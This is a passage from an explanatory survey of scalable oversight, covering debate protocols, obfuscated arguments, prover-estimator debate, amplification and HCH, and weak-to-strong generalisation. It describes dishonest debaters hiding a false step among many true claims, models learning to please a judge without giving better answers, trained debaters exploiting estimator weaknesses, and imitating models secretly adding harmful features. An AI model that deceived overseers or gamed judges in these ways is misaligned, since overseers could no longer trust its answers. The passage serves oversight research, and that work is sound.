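| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification, with pointers to texts of any length | R |

EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, and R contains all the problems that a program can solve at all. HCH, in the post's title, is an idealised form of amplification in which a person answers each question with the help of a model that answers exactly as that person would with the same help.

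Amplification reaches EXP by splitting a long computation into tiny steps. Suppose the human wants to know what is in position 7 of a simple computer's memory after a million steps. The human asks the model what was in positions 6, 7 and 8 one step earlier, and works out the answer from a fixed rule. Each of the model's answers depends in the same way on the step before it, back to the start. One million takes only 20 bits to write, so short questions can refer to a computation with exponentially many steps.

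Hubinger first thought this form of amplification could reach only PSPACE, because his earlier method put the computer's entire memory in each question. Asking about one memory position at a time removed that limit. Pointers extend amplification to still harder problems, because the human can work with a text of unlimited length while reading only a small part of it.

EXP ranks above PSPACE in the table because the proof lets amplification rely on an exponentially long series of answers. A single wrong answer could make every answer that depends on it wrong, so a higher rank does not mean greater safety.

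### If the players are not perfect

All these results assume optimal play, and the effect of a weak player depends on the protocol. In sum-check, a weak prover may fail to convince the judge of a true claim, but he still has at most a 5/*p* chance of convincing her of a false one, because that bound applies to every prover. In debate, a weak opponent can cause the judge to accept a false claim. If Bob had not noticed that Alice's count for 8 to 15 was wrong, he might have sent the judge to check 7, and Alice would have won.

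A debate transcript shows only one line of argument, so it is good evidence for the answer only if both sides made their strongest arguments. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go and infers that the winner is probably stronger. They offer the complexity classes only as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The honest debater may also need exponential computation, which real models can't perform.

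One critic of Hubinger's comparison argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so nobody can build the perfect models that the proofs describe. A defender replied that P in the analogy stands for whatever a human can do unaided, and that machines may well do more. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't address how well debate works when both models are good, not perfect.

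Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with imperfect players. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two AI agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could not lie about the pixels themselves, which made the judge's task much safer than assessing claims in ordinary language.

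Even perfect players need a judge who answers the final small question correctly. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 times 13. Alice can claim that there are 32 primes below 128, one too many, and give true counts for every range that does not contain 91. Bob can honestly object only to the ranges that contain 91, so the debate narrows to that number, and the judge sides with Alice. A judge who is right about almost every number is still easy to fool, because the liar can choose where the debate ends. In sum-check, the judge picks the final question at random by flipping coins. If she gets g wrong at one in a thousand points, her chance of accepting a false claim rises by at most one in a thousand.

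## Does the gain survive when the honest side has limited computing power?

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half of the range to dispute because he can count the primes in each half. But a debater can be certain that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

Suppose N is a 617-digit number, the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims that N is prime. She splits the possible factors, up to the square root of N, into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he guesses, Alice splits that half again. To lead the judge to an actual factor, he would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

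Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They doubted that the example with N would fool a judge, because Bob might convince her that finding factors is much harder than following his test. But they found that a dishonest debater can build similar arguments for many other claims.

### One false step among a thousand

They give a recipe from logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks an unrelated statement B that is as likely as not to be true, and makes two claims:

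1. If B is true, then F is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then F is true.

If B is true, claim 1 is false. If B is false, claim 1 is trivially true, so claim 2 is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and Bob cannot tell which unless he can determine whether B is true. Alice then defends both claims in the same way, using a new statement each time. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

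If the judge examines one of these claims at random, it will almost certainly be true. In a sound argument it would always be true, so passing the check favours Alice by a factor of only 1,024/1,023. The judge would have to examine 922 claims to have a 90% chance of finding the false one. Bob can honestly say that one claim is false and that he doesn't know which, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

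Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem in debates between people about physics puzzles, such as how a ball on a string moves. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they studied. Honest arguments were also long, and two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out. At the most detailed level, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for a claim was about 100% versus 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano did not report how often obfuscation won, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

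An experienced physicist may sense that an argument's approach is suspicious. But if that sense comes from having solved hundreds of problems, it is hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

Debate between players with unlimited computing power can let a judge decide any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the players are limited to polynomial time, she can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, where one prover writes a single proof and the judge checks it using coin tosses. Later rounds of debate might still reduce how much she has to read, but they would not let her decide any more problems.

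### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. She cannot hide a false step if Bob can check every step. Bob points to one step, and the judge asks a human about that step alone. An honest debater needs only slightly more time than it takes to carry out the argument once, and can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Both sides also need to predict accurately how a person would judge each step.

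The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. Developers need these judgements only during training. Afterwards, they accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

The judge also has little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that for a computation with *s* simple steps, she needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which give the location of the disputed step and three of Alice's values. That is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The paper's wider result for all of PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It is an open question whether limited debaters could manage with so few bits.

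People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider human judgements that vary. Alice then states how likely a person is to agree with each step, which gives her a new way to cheat. If she shifts the probabilities of 10,000 steps by 0.0001 each, every error is too small for the judge to notice, but together they could add up to a completely different conclusion.

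The theorem therefore requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that for some number K, changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the saving disappears once K reaches roughly the square root of the number of steps.

Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study, claiming that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. With K = 1, "close enough" means within 1/600, and the published protocol uses about 20 million ratings to measure the share that precisely. This number stays the same however long the argument is, but it is far too large to be practical. A tighter analysis could probably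 reduce it. The theorem also guarantees only that the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, so developers would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write everything out. A model that had written a large program would have to explain why every part of it works. This again rules out arguments too long to write down, although the original hope for debate was that the judge could rely on such arguments after seeing only a small part of them.

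### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate again lets Alice reveal only part of an argument, but Bob no longer has to find the false part. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out these rules:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice has a chance of a small reward, equal to the probability Bob gave her answer.
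2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the whole question. If it differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
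4. Alice picks one part, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that part.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose she has split a false claim into ten parts, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. Exactly one part is false, but neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that the whole claim is false and that each part has a 90% chance of being true. These statements are consistent because he also says that exactly one part is false.

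Now Alice picks a part for the human to check and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. To gain, she would have to know more than Bob about where the error is.

A dishonest Bob could say the same things about a true claim. Alice would then know that all ten parts are true, so she could pick any of them, say that 90% is too low and gain 0.1. But Bob would have turned an error of 100% about the whole claim into errors of 10% about its parts, and another split could reduce them to 1%.

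The protocol limits this with its own stability condition. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the whole must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

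The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can split the question in a stable way into parts that end in something a person can judge, and that she can answer every part correctly. After *d* rounds of splitting, her average payoff is then at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If Alice instead answers only a share *p* of questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average payoff to

*p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

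where η is as small as we like, though a smaller η costs Bob more work. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

If the assumptions fail, an honest Alice may lose even when she is right. Developers could notice the failure because Alice's average payoff would stay below the expected level. The limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff does not depend on the assumptions, so the protocol errs towards rejecting arguments. It therefore rejects long, delicate proofs along with the obfuscated arguments they resemble. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead prove mathematical claims in Lean.

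The protocol also has practical limits. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096, so developers would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal. Checking parts at random, with ten parts in each round, would take about 100,000 debates.

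The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Three of the corrected version's authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

### Doing without a truthful opponent

Debate assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth and is about as capable as its opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops this assumption by using a single prover.

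Most of Chen and colleagues' protocols work only if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the answers change. One of Goldwasser and Kalai's schemes for computations that rely on outside help has the same requirement. Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depended on every answer would not mean much.

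For a robust computation, the judge only has to check a random sample of the answers. Such sampling doesn't catch an obfuscated argument, because the argument's conclusion depends on a single false step.

Some of the protocols use checksums and others use cryptography to stop the prover from changing its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for databases with a special algebraic structure, in which the judge needs only one query.

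*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to hold the prover to its answers that takes less computation. A judge who controls the computer that runs an AI model can save the model's state and restore it later. She asks one question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot tailor its second answer to that question. This gives her much the same advantage as putting two provers in separate rooms, and it requires no cryptographic assumptions. But the protection fails if the model can store information somewhere the judge does not restore.

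The researchers measured the computing required, using the same kind of judge that Irving and colleagues used in their experiment on handwritten digits. The computation queried the judge on many six-pixel views of one image and took a majority vote on a proposed digit. The test used 50 images with fairly clear majorities.

As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the median number of answers checked stayed between 74 and 80. About 30% of the votes would have to change to alter a typical result, so the chance that 80 random checks would miss every false vote is less than one in a trillion. Verification was slower than running the vote directly until there were about seven million views. At 67 million, verification took an eighth as long as the direct vote, but the prover took about 60 times as long.

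### Judges who make mistakes

The theorems about debate and single provers treat human judgements as the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. A dishonest debater could steer towards those questions, as Alice did with the judge who thought 91 was prime.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions one model and sometimes makes mistakes when checking its replies. The person accepts a claim once passed checks have provided a fixed amount of evidence, and rejects it as soon as one check fails. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

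Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.5, and a true claim passes with probability 0.98. The table shows how often each kind of claim passes every check.

| Checks | False claim passes, at most | True claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

If the person wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, only five checks will do.

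Weaker checks may make both targets impossible to meet. If a conference schedule has 1,000 requirements and a single conflict, an organiser would have to check 950 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. If she mistakenly sees a conflict in 2% of her checks, she will reject almost every correct schedule. Obfuscation creates the same difficulty, because it leaves the judge with many checks that each reveal very little.

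Splitting a review into small checks can still help if each check becomes much easier. In an example from Zhang and colleagues that assumes levels of difficulty, five random checks of a matrix product meet both targets, but computing the product directly with the same total effort does not. Their simulations used a second model as the judge and involved no people, so the error rates to expect from human judges are still unknown.

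### Experiments with models and people

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but developers also have to train models to find them. The proof for prover-estimator debate relies on a procedure for constructing Bob that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator games and found that the models did not reliably learn the intended strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into play that revealed nothing useful.

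Simpler forms of debate have done better. Early attempts to train models to debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a significant improvement from training models to debate copies of themselves.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether debate stops models from learning to please a judge without giving better answers. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. When they trained one model without an opponent, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and fell. Debate training reduced this problem. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had the correct answers, which developers will not have for the questions where they most need oversight.

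Many experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In the version *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, the judge answers questions about a 5,000- to 8,000-word story without reading it. The debaters have read it and can show her verified quotations. Guessing would give her the right answer 50% of the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the judge was capable enough. It helped when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when a smaller Qwen3.5 model judged a large one. These judges are themselves strong models, so the results don't show how much weaker than the debaters a judge can be before debate stops helping.

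Results with human judges are less encouraging, though the best recent evidence concerns simpler methods than debate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions that were hard for non-experts. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to accuracy overall, but improved it on the questions the model had got wrong.

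In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and half also received guidance from the model on how to check them. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The earlier success probably came partly from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage will shrink as models become able to correctly answer more of the questions their judges can.

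## Can many copies of one overseer do better than that overseer?

Debate is meant to make hard questions easy enough for the same judge to decide, while amplification is meant to build a stronger judge from many copies of a weak one. The copies have the same knowledge and faults as the original, so anything they add has to come from how they divide the work.

### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how a person, H, could train a model, X, to answer questions that H cannot answer alone. Four processes run side by side:

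1. H receives a question and asks a smaller one that would help. A copy of X answers it. After a few such subquestions, H answers the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies. It then stands in for H, because X needs far more examples than a person could supply.
3. The stand-in answers a large number of questions with the help of copies of X.
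4. X learns to give the same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

X's first answers are random, so H can initially answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the easy subquestions to X and answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M. The method is to keep training M to imitate Amp(M).

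Suppose every question leads to two subquestions. After one round, X imitates a person working alone. After two rounds, it imitates a person with two such helpers, a team of three, and after three rounds, a team of seven. After thirty rounds, the team has about a billion members. Each round adds only one level of splitting to what X has already learned, so nobody has to assemble this team.

The program AlphaZero learned Go in a similar way, by searching ahead from a position and then training a network to predict the search's result. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how H combines the replies.

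Christiano calls the ideal limit of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH a person, Hugh, can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Every link in the chain is the same person, and Hugh relies on each copy because it does what he would do.

If Hugh had unlimited time and paper, he could play every part in this tree himself, one after another. HCH therefore cannot settle anything that Hugh could not settle by thinking for long enough, as Christiano accepts. In this sense the tree adds nothing beyond its first link. But a real Hugh might have only an hour, and the tree might do in that hour what would take him a million years. This is why amplification ranked so high in Hubinger's comparison, although each person in the tree does very little.

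### A question split across two levels

Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Suppose the designs are a tram line and a bus line. The person at the top asks which would be more useful, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each.

The copy that receives the question about cost asks three questions of its own:

- What would each line cost to build? The tram would cost $400 million and the bus line $150 million.
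- What would each cost to run? The tram would cost $10 million a year and the bus line $22 million.
- How much less should a cost count if it comes later? It should count 4% less for each year of delay.

Over 30 years, the bus line costs about $42 million less. The copy reports this conclusion to the person at the top, who weighs it against the other two answers.

Nobody in the tree had to understand the whole problem. But the 4% discount rate is partly a judgement about how much the city should care about its future residents, and the person at the top never saw it. At 2%, the tram would be about $19 million cheaper. The final answer reflects that person's values only if the copy at the bottom chose the rate that person would have chosen, or if somebody mentioned the choice to them.

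### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. A short program took the place of H. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, it asked where the item would be after 20, and then where an item starting from that position would be after another 20. Each of these questions split into two about 10 shuffles, and so on down to single shuffles, which the program could look up.

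The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Its training called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

At each level, the model was slightly less accurate than the combination it was imitating. That combination was slightly less accurate than the model was on the easier questions below, because each hard answer depended on several easier ones. Both losses stayed small in these tasks.

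The splitting program already determined every answer, so the model could learn only what the program implied. The model saved effort, because applying the splitting rules directly, level by level, would have been inefficient. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems.

### People who saw only part of a problem

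The research organisation Ought (2020) tested splitting with human participants. In each trial, someone read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They supported this claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations from the review. Another reader added quotations that counted against each step.

The judges had not read the review. Each judgement covered one step, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and several people judged each step. The main claim passed only if all its steps passed.

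This procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the results, and three other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%.

In a simpler version, judges saw the main claim with quotations and no smaller claims in between. They were right 65% of the time, and the experiment was too small to show a real difference between the two versions. Judges who saw no quotations did no better than chance. The quotations helped, but Ought did not show that dividing an argument among several judges adds anything to what one judge can do with the quotations.

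Some errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the clues to their age were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the mistake.

In an earlier experiment in 2018, Ought had 103 volunteers work on programming problems in relay. Each had ten minutes before handing their notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. The longest relay involved 41 people and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody had time to find.

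Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and many problems received only a few turns. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Another said that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn, in which case the solution was one person's work rather than the relay's.

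### Do hard problems split?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth heard the second player's account and thought the result was predictable. He argued that anyone who has worked in a company knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He said he was putting this more harshly than he believed, but his examples are hard to dismiss. In one, a business owner who knows no law writes a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. An owner who is also a legal expert will usually write a better one, although people have had centuries to learn how to divide this job.

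An engineer in the discussion explained why this happens. On his projects, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was sometimes to find out that the customer needed something different. Ten people could design a better device than one, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed. The ten did better only because they talked constantly and came to understand much of one another's work.

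This is an argument for collapse, because if a problem does not split, the tree can solve it only if one copy can solve it in the time allowed. Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But he objects that amplification would have to split nearly everything that matters for making AI safe, and that one important subproblem that does not split could be enough to defeat it.

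Christiano and colleagues had already compared copies of a model to human organisations and drawn the opposite conclusion. Organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, and copies trained only to answer their questions should have neither problem. The copies can also work one after another, so they are not limited to tasks that can be done in parallel. The team does not need to be efficient, because even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X still has something better to imitate.

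But the team has to do better than a single copy in every round. If at some point ten copies do no better than one, X has nothing more to learn from them, and training stops improving it.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that identical copies have a further advantage. Once a model has learned an elaborate procedure, every copy can follow it, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee. Wentworth agreed and said researchers should test this on people. He was less impressed by Shah's observation that a hundred rounds of training could imitate a team of 2¹⁰⁰, since bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow.

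They also disagreed about how much a shared goal helps. Wei Dai, who has written critically about amplification, pointed out that economic theories of inefficient organisations usually assume that members want different things. Wentworth answered that people with the same goal still struggle to find out how their choices affect one another. In one shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They saved most of that time by putting a price on the risk and letting everyone decide for themselves. The residents had lacked information, and copies of one person could have the same problem.

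### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai objects that splitting a task can lose knowledge the overseer already has. A skilled translator may know how a sentence should sound without being able to state the rules she follows. She can use this knowledge when she receives the whole sentence, but some of it is lost if she must divide the sentence among copies of herself who each see a few words.

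The tree could then do worse than its own first link. Dai thinks people may have similar unspoken knowledge about how to understand a request and remain corrigible, or open to correction. Christiano admits that amplification would lose some abilities and calls the result an "impoverished overseer". Dai doubts that such an overseer would still be corrigible enough.

Christiano's reason for keeping the pieces small is that a clever enough message might trick or manipulate a person, and a model that imitates the person would inherit the weakness. Suppose a certain phrase makes every copy behave badly. If each copy sees only one word, and other copies work out how the words relate, the tree might understand the message without any copy reading the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the tree to produce the phrase in its own reasoning, which should be harder.

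Christiano's goal, which he calls *security amplification*, is that each round should make it harder to find an input that causes bad behaviour. He later concluded that this way of dividing up messages could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible. Even if it does work, it conflicts with Dai's concern, because pieces small enough to hide a dangerous phrase may also be too small for the translator to work with.

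A related worry concerns the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for flashes of insight he could not explain. If nobody can break an insight down into steps, it is unclear how a tree of ordinary people could arrive at it. Christiano answers that the people in the tree can check whether Ramanujan's past claims were true, and trust the next one if they were.

The schoolteacher did this with the notebook of eclipses, and it has the same weakness when nobody can check the new claim, because a source that wanted to earn trust and abuse it later would have the same record.

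### When nobody sees the whole

Yudkowsky's 2018 objections also apply to a tree that works very well. He imagines copies who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus. Together they have to invent an advanced method for training neural networks that nobody can understand without calculus. He doubts they could do it at all, which would be a collapse. If they did succeed, he thinks they would be like clerks carrying out the steps of a computer program by hand without knowing what it is for.

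He compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters to produce sensible replies. The man cannot make those replies reflect his own taste in food, because he doesn't know when they are about food. Likewise, the good intentions of people in a tree cannot influence a plan that none of them understands.

Hubinger's method for exponentially long computations illustrates his point. Each person in the tree could work out their single memory position perfectly without knowing whether the program was designing a vaccine or a weapon. The tree can compute far more than its first link could alone, but the first link's good character is no longer a reason to trust the result.

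Christiano replied that he had never claimed that a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In his view, systems become harmful when something in them searches for ways to achieve a harmful goal. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search. He agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful search without realising it, and that amplification would then have failed. He wanted to test by experiment whether difficult work can be divided without this happening.

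Wentworth described one way a harmful search could begin by accident. Suppose one copy in a million ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some alarming claim. A tree of a billion copies would produce about a thousand such messages. The copies above would pass on the ones they found most convincing, so the messages that reached the top would be unusually persuasive, whether or not they were true. This could happen even if every copy were honest, and a larger tree would make the problem worse.

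Yudkowsky's other objection is that the copies will not be exact. He would not be very worried if each were simply a slightly less intelligent Hugh. But if all we know is that people cannot tell the copies from Hugh, the copies could have any fault that people cannot detect. For example, they might write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly sends out radio signals. Yudkowsky also thinks that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program whose Go play scholars could not tell from a particular master's would have to be more capable than one that only beat him. The model that imitates Hugh might therefore already be too powerful to trust.

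Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is unrealistic. He relies instead on the overseer being more capable than the model it trains, because the overseer is a person with many copies of the previous model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes this oversight as a separate step, in which Amp(M) inspects M during training. But an overseer that is generally more capable than the model might still not know everything the model knows.

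### Universality

Christiano calls an overseer *universal* if it knows everything that the systems it oversees know. To make this more precise, take some quantity X, such as next year's rainfall. Let *T* be the tree's estimate of X and *M* the model's estimate. Write E for what we ourselves would expect. Roughly, the tree dominates the model if

E[X | what we learn about *T* and *M*] = E[*T* | what we learn about *T* and *M*].

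If we hear that the tree predicts 70 centimetres and the model predicts 40, we should then expect 70, because we would assume that the tree had already taken into account whatever led the model to predict 40. The tree is universal if this holds for every quantity and every model, provided the tree always has slightly more computing power than the model.

Suppose a model has found rules of thumb that fit past data, such as that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies, and draws conclusions from them. A tree with access to the data can check how well each rule fits, accept the rules that fit well and follow the same reasoning, so it gains the model's knowledge. If this worked in general, we would not expect a model to get a hidden feature past the tree.

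Nobody has proved that any tree achieves universality, and Christiano does not expect the practical versions he lists to achieve it without further ideas. The definition also measures the tree against our own beliefs, so a universal tree must know everything we know. A tree whose members see only small pieces of a problem may lose some of that knowledge, as Dai feared, and would then not be universal. Christiano suggests judging such a tree from a similarly limited point of view, but somebody would still have to decide whether that point of view was good enough.

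### When the copies share every blind spot

Even a small error rate is a serious problem if one bad answer can spoil every answer that depends on it. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time and each answer depends on ten copies. After one round, the answer is bad about 10% of the time. After two rounds, it depends on a hundred copies and is bad 63% of the time.

Christiano's remedy, *reliability amplification*, is to have three copies discuss each question and vote. If the copies fail independently and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.03%. An answer that depends on ten such votes is then bad about 0.3% of the time, compared with 1% for a single copy. Repeating both steps can make the tree more capable and more reliable.

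Voting can fail even when the copies are independent. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies cannot agree on a good one, voting may not help. A bad copy that is much more intelligent than the other two could also persuade them to make a bad choice.

If all three copies fail on the same questions, the vote changes nothing, and the error rate climbs to 10% and then 63% as before. Voting removes only mistakes that a copy makes on some attempts but not others. The language models in the panels discussed earlier also shared mistakes, even though they came from different developers.

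Copies with the same blind spots can still add something if they look at different things. One overseer could not read a million pages of company records in a day, but ten thousand copies could read a hundred pages each. Together they would have information that the single overseer lacked.

They can also sometimes get around a blind spot by splitting the question differently. Suppose the overseer makes the same mistake as the judge in the prime-counting debate and believes that 91 is prime. If she asks a thousand copies of herself whether it is prime, they will all say yes. But if she asks separate copies to divide 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the copy dividing by 7 will find no remainder. All the copies share the false belief, but they can still divide correctly because division does not depend on it. However, someone has to decide to split the question this way, and an overseer who is sure that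 91 is prime may see no reason to.

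## How far does oversight reach when each model supervises a stronger one?

Copies of one overseer all have the same knowledge. A stronger model may have more, and a weak supervisor might be able to draw it out even while lacking it. If the stronger model then supervises a still stronger one, the chain could extend to models that its first link could never have judged.

### Students that outperform their teachers

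Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a single step of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on the correct answers to a task and had it answer new questions. Then they trained a much larger model on those answers, including the mistakes. The larger model was nearly always more accurate than the smaller one, an effect they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

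They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

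Burns and colleagues think the student improves on its teacher because it already knows a great deal from reading human text, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. The training experiment by Goel and colleagues suggested that the teacher may also contribute knowledge the student lacks.

The student may still learn its teacher's mistakes if training goes on too long. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Someone with the correct answers could stop training when accuracy peaked, but a real overseer would not have those answers.

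Burns and colleagues also tried *bootstrapping*, in which the small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then teaches an even larger one. Their chains had three steps and two intermediate models.

| Task | Gap recovered in one step | Effect of adding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
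| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | None |

The chess result makes sense because small steps worked much better than large ones in chess. On the other tasks, a larger gap between teacher and student did not reduce the share recovered, so intermediate models had little to fix. The bootstrapping results for the language and chatbot tasks came from preliminary experiments.

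For language tasks, changing the training method helped far more than using a chain of models. Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tested several methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from rewarding confidence.

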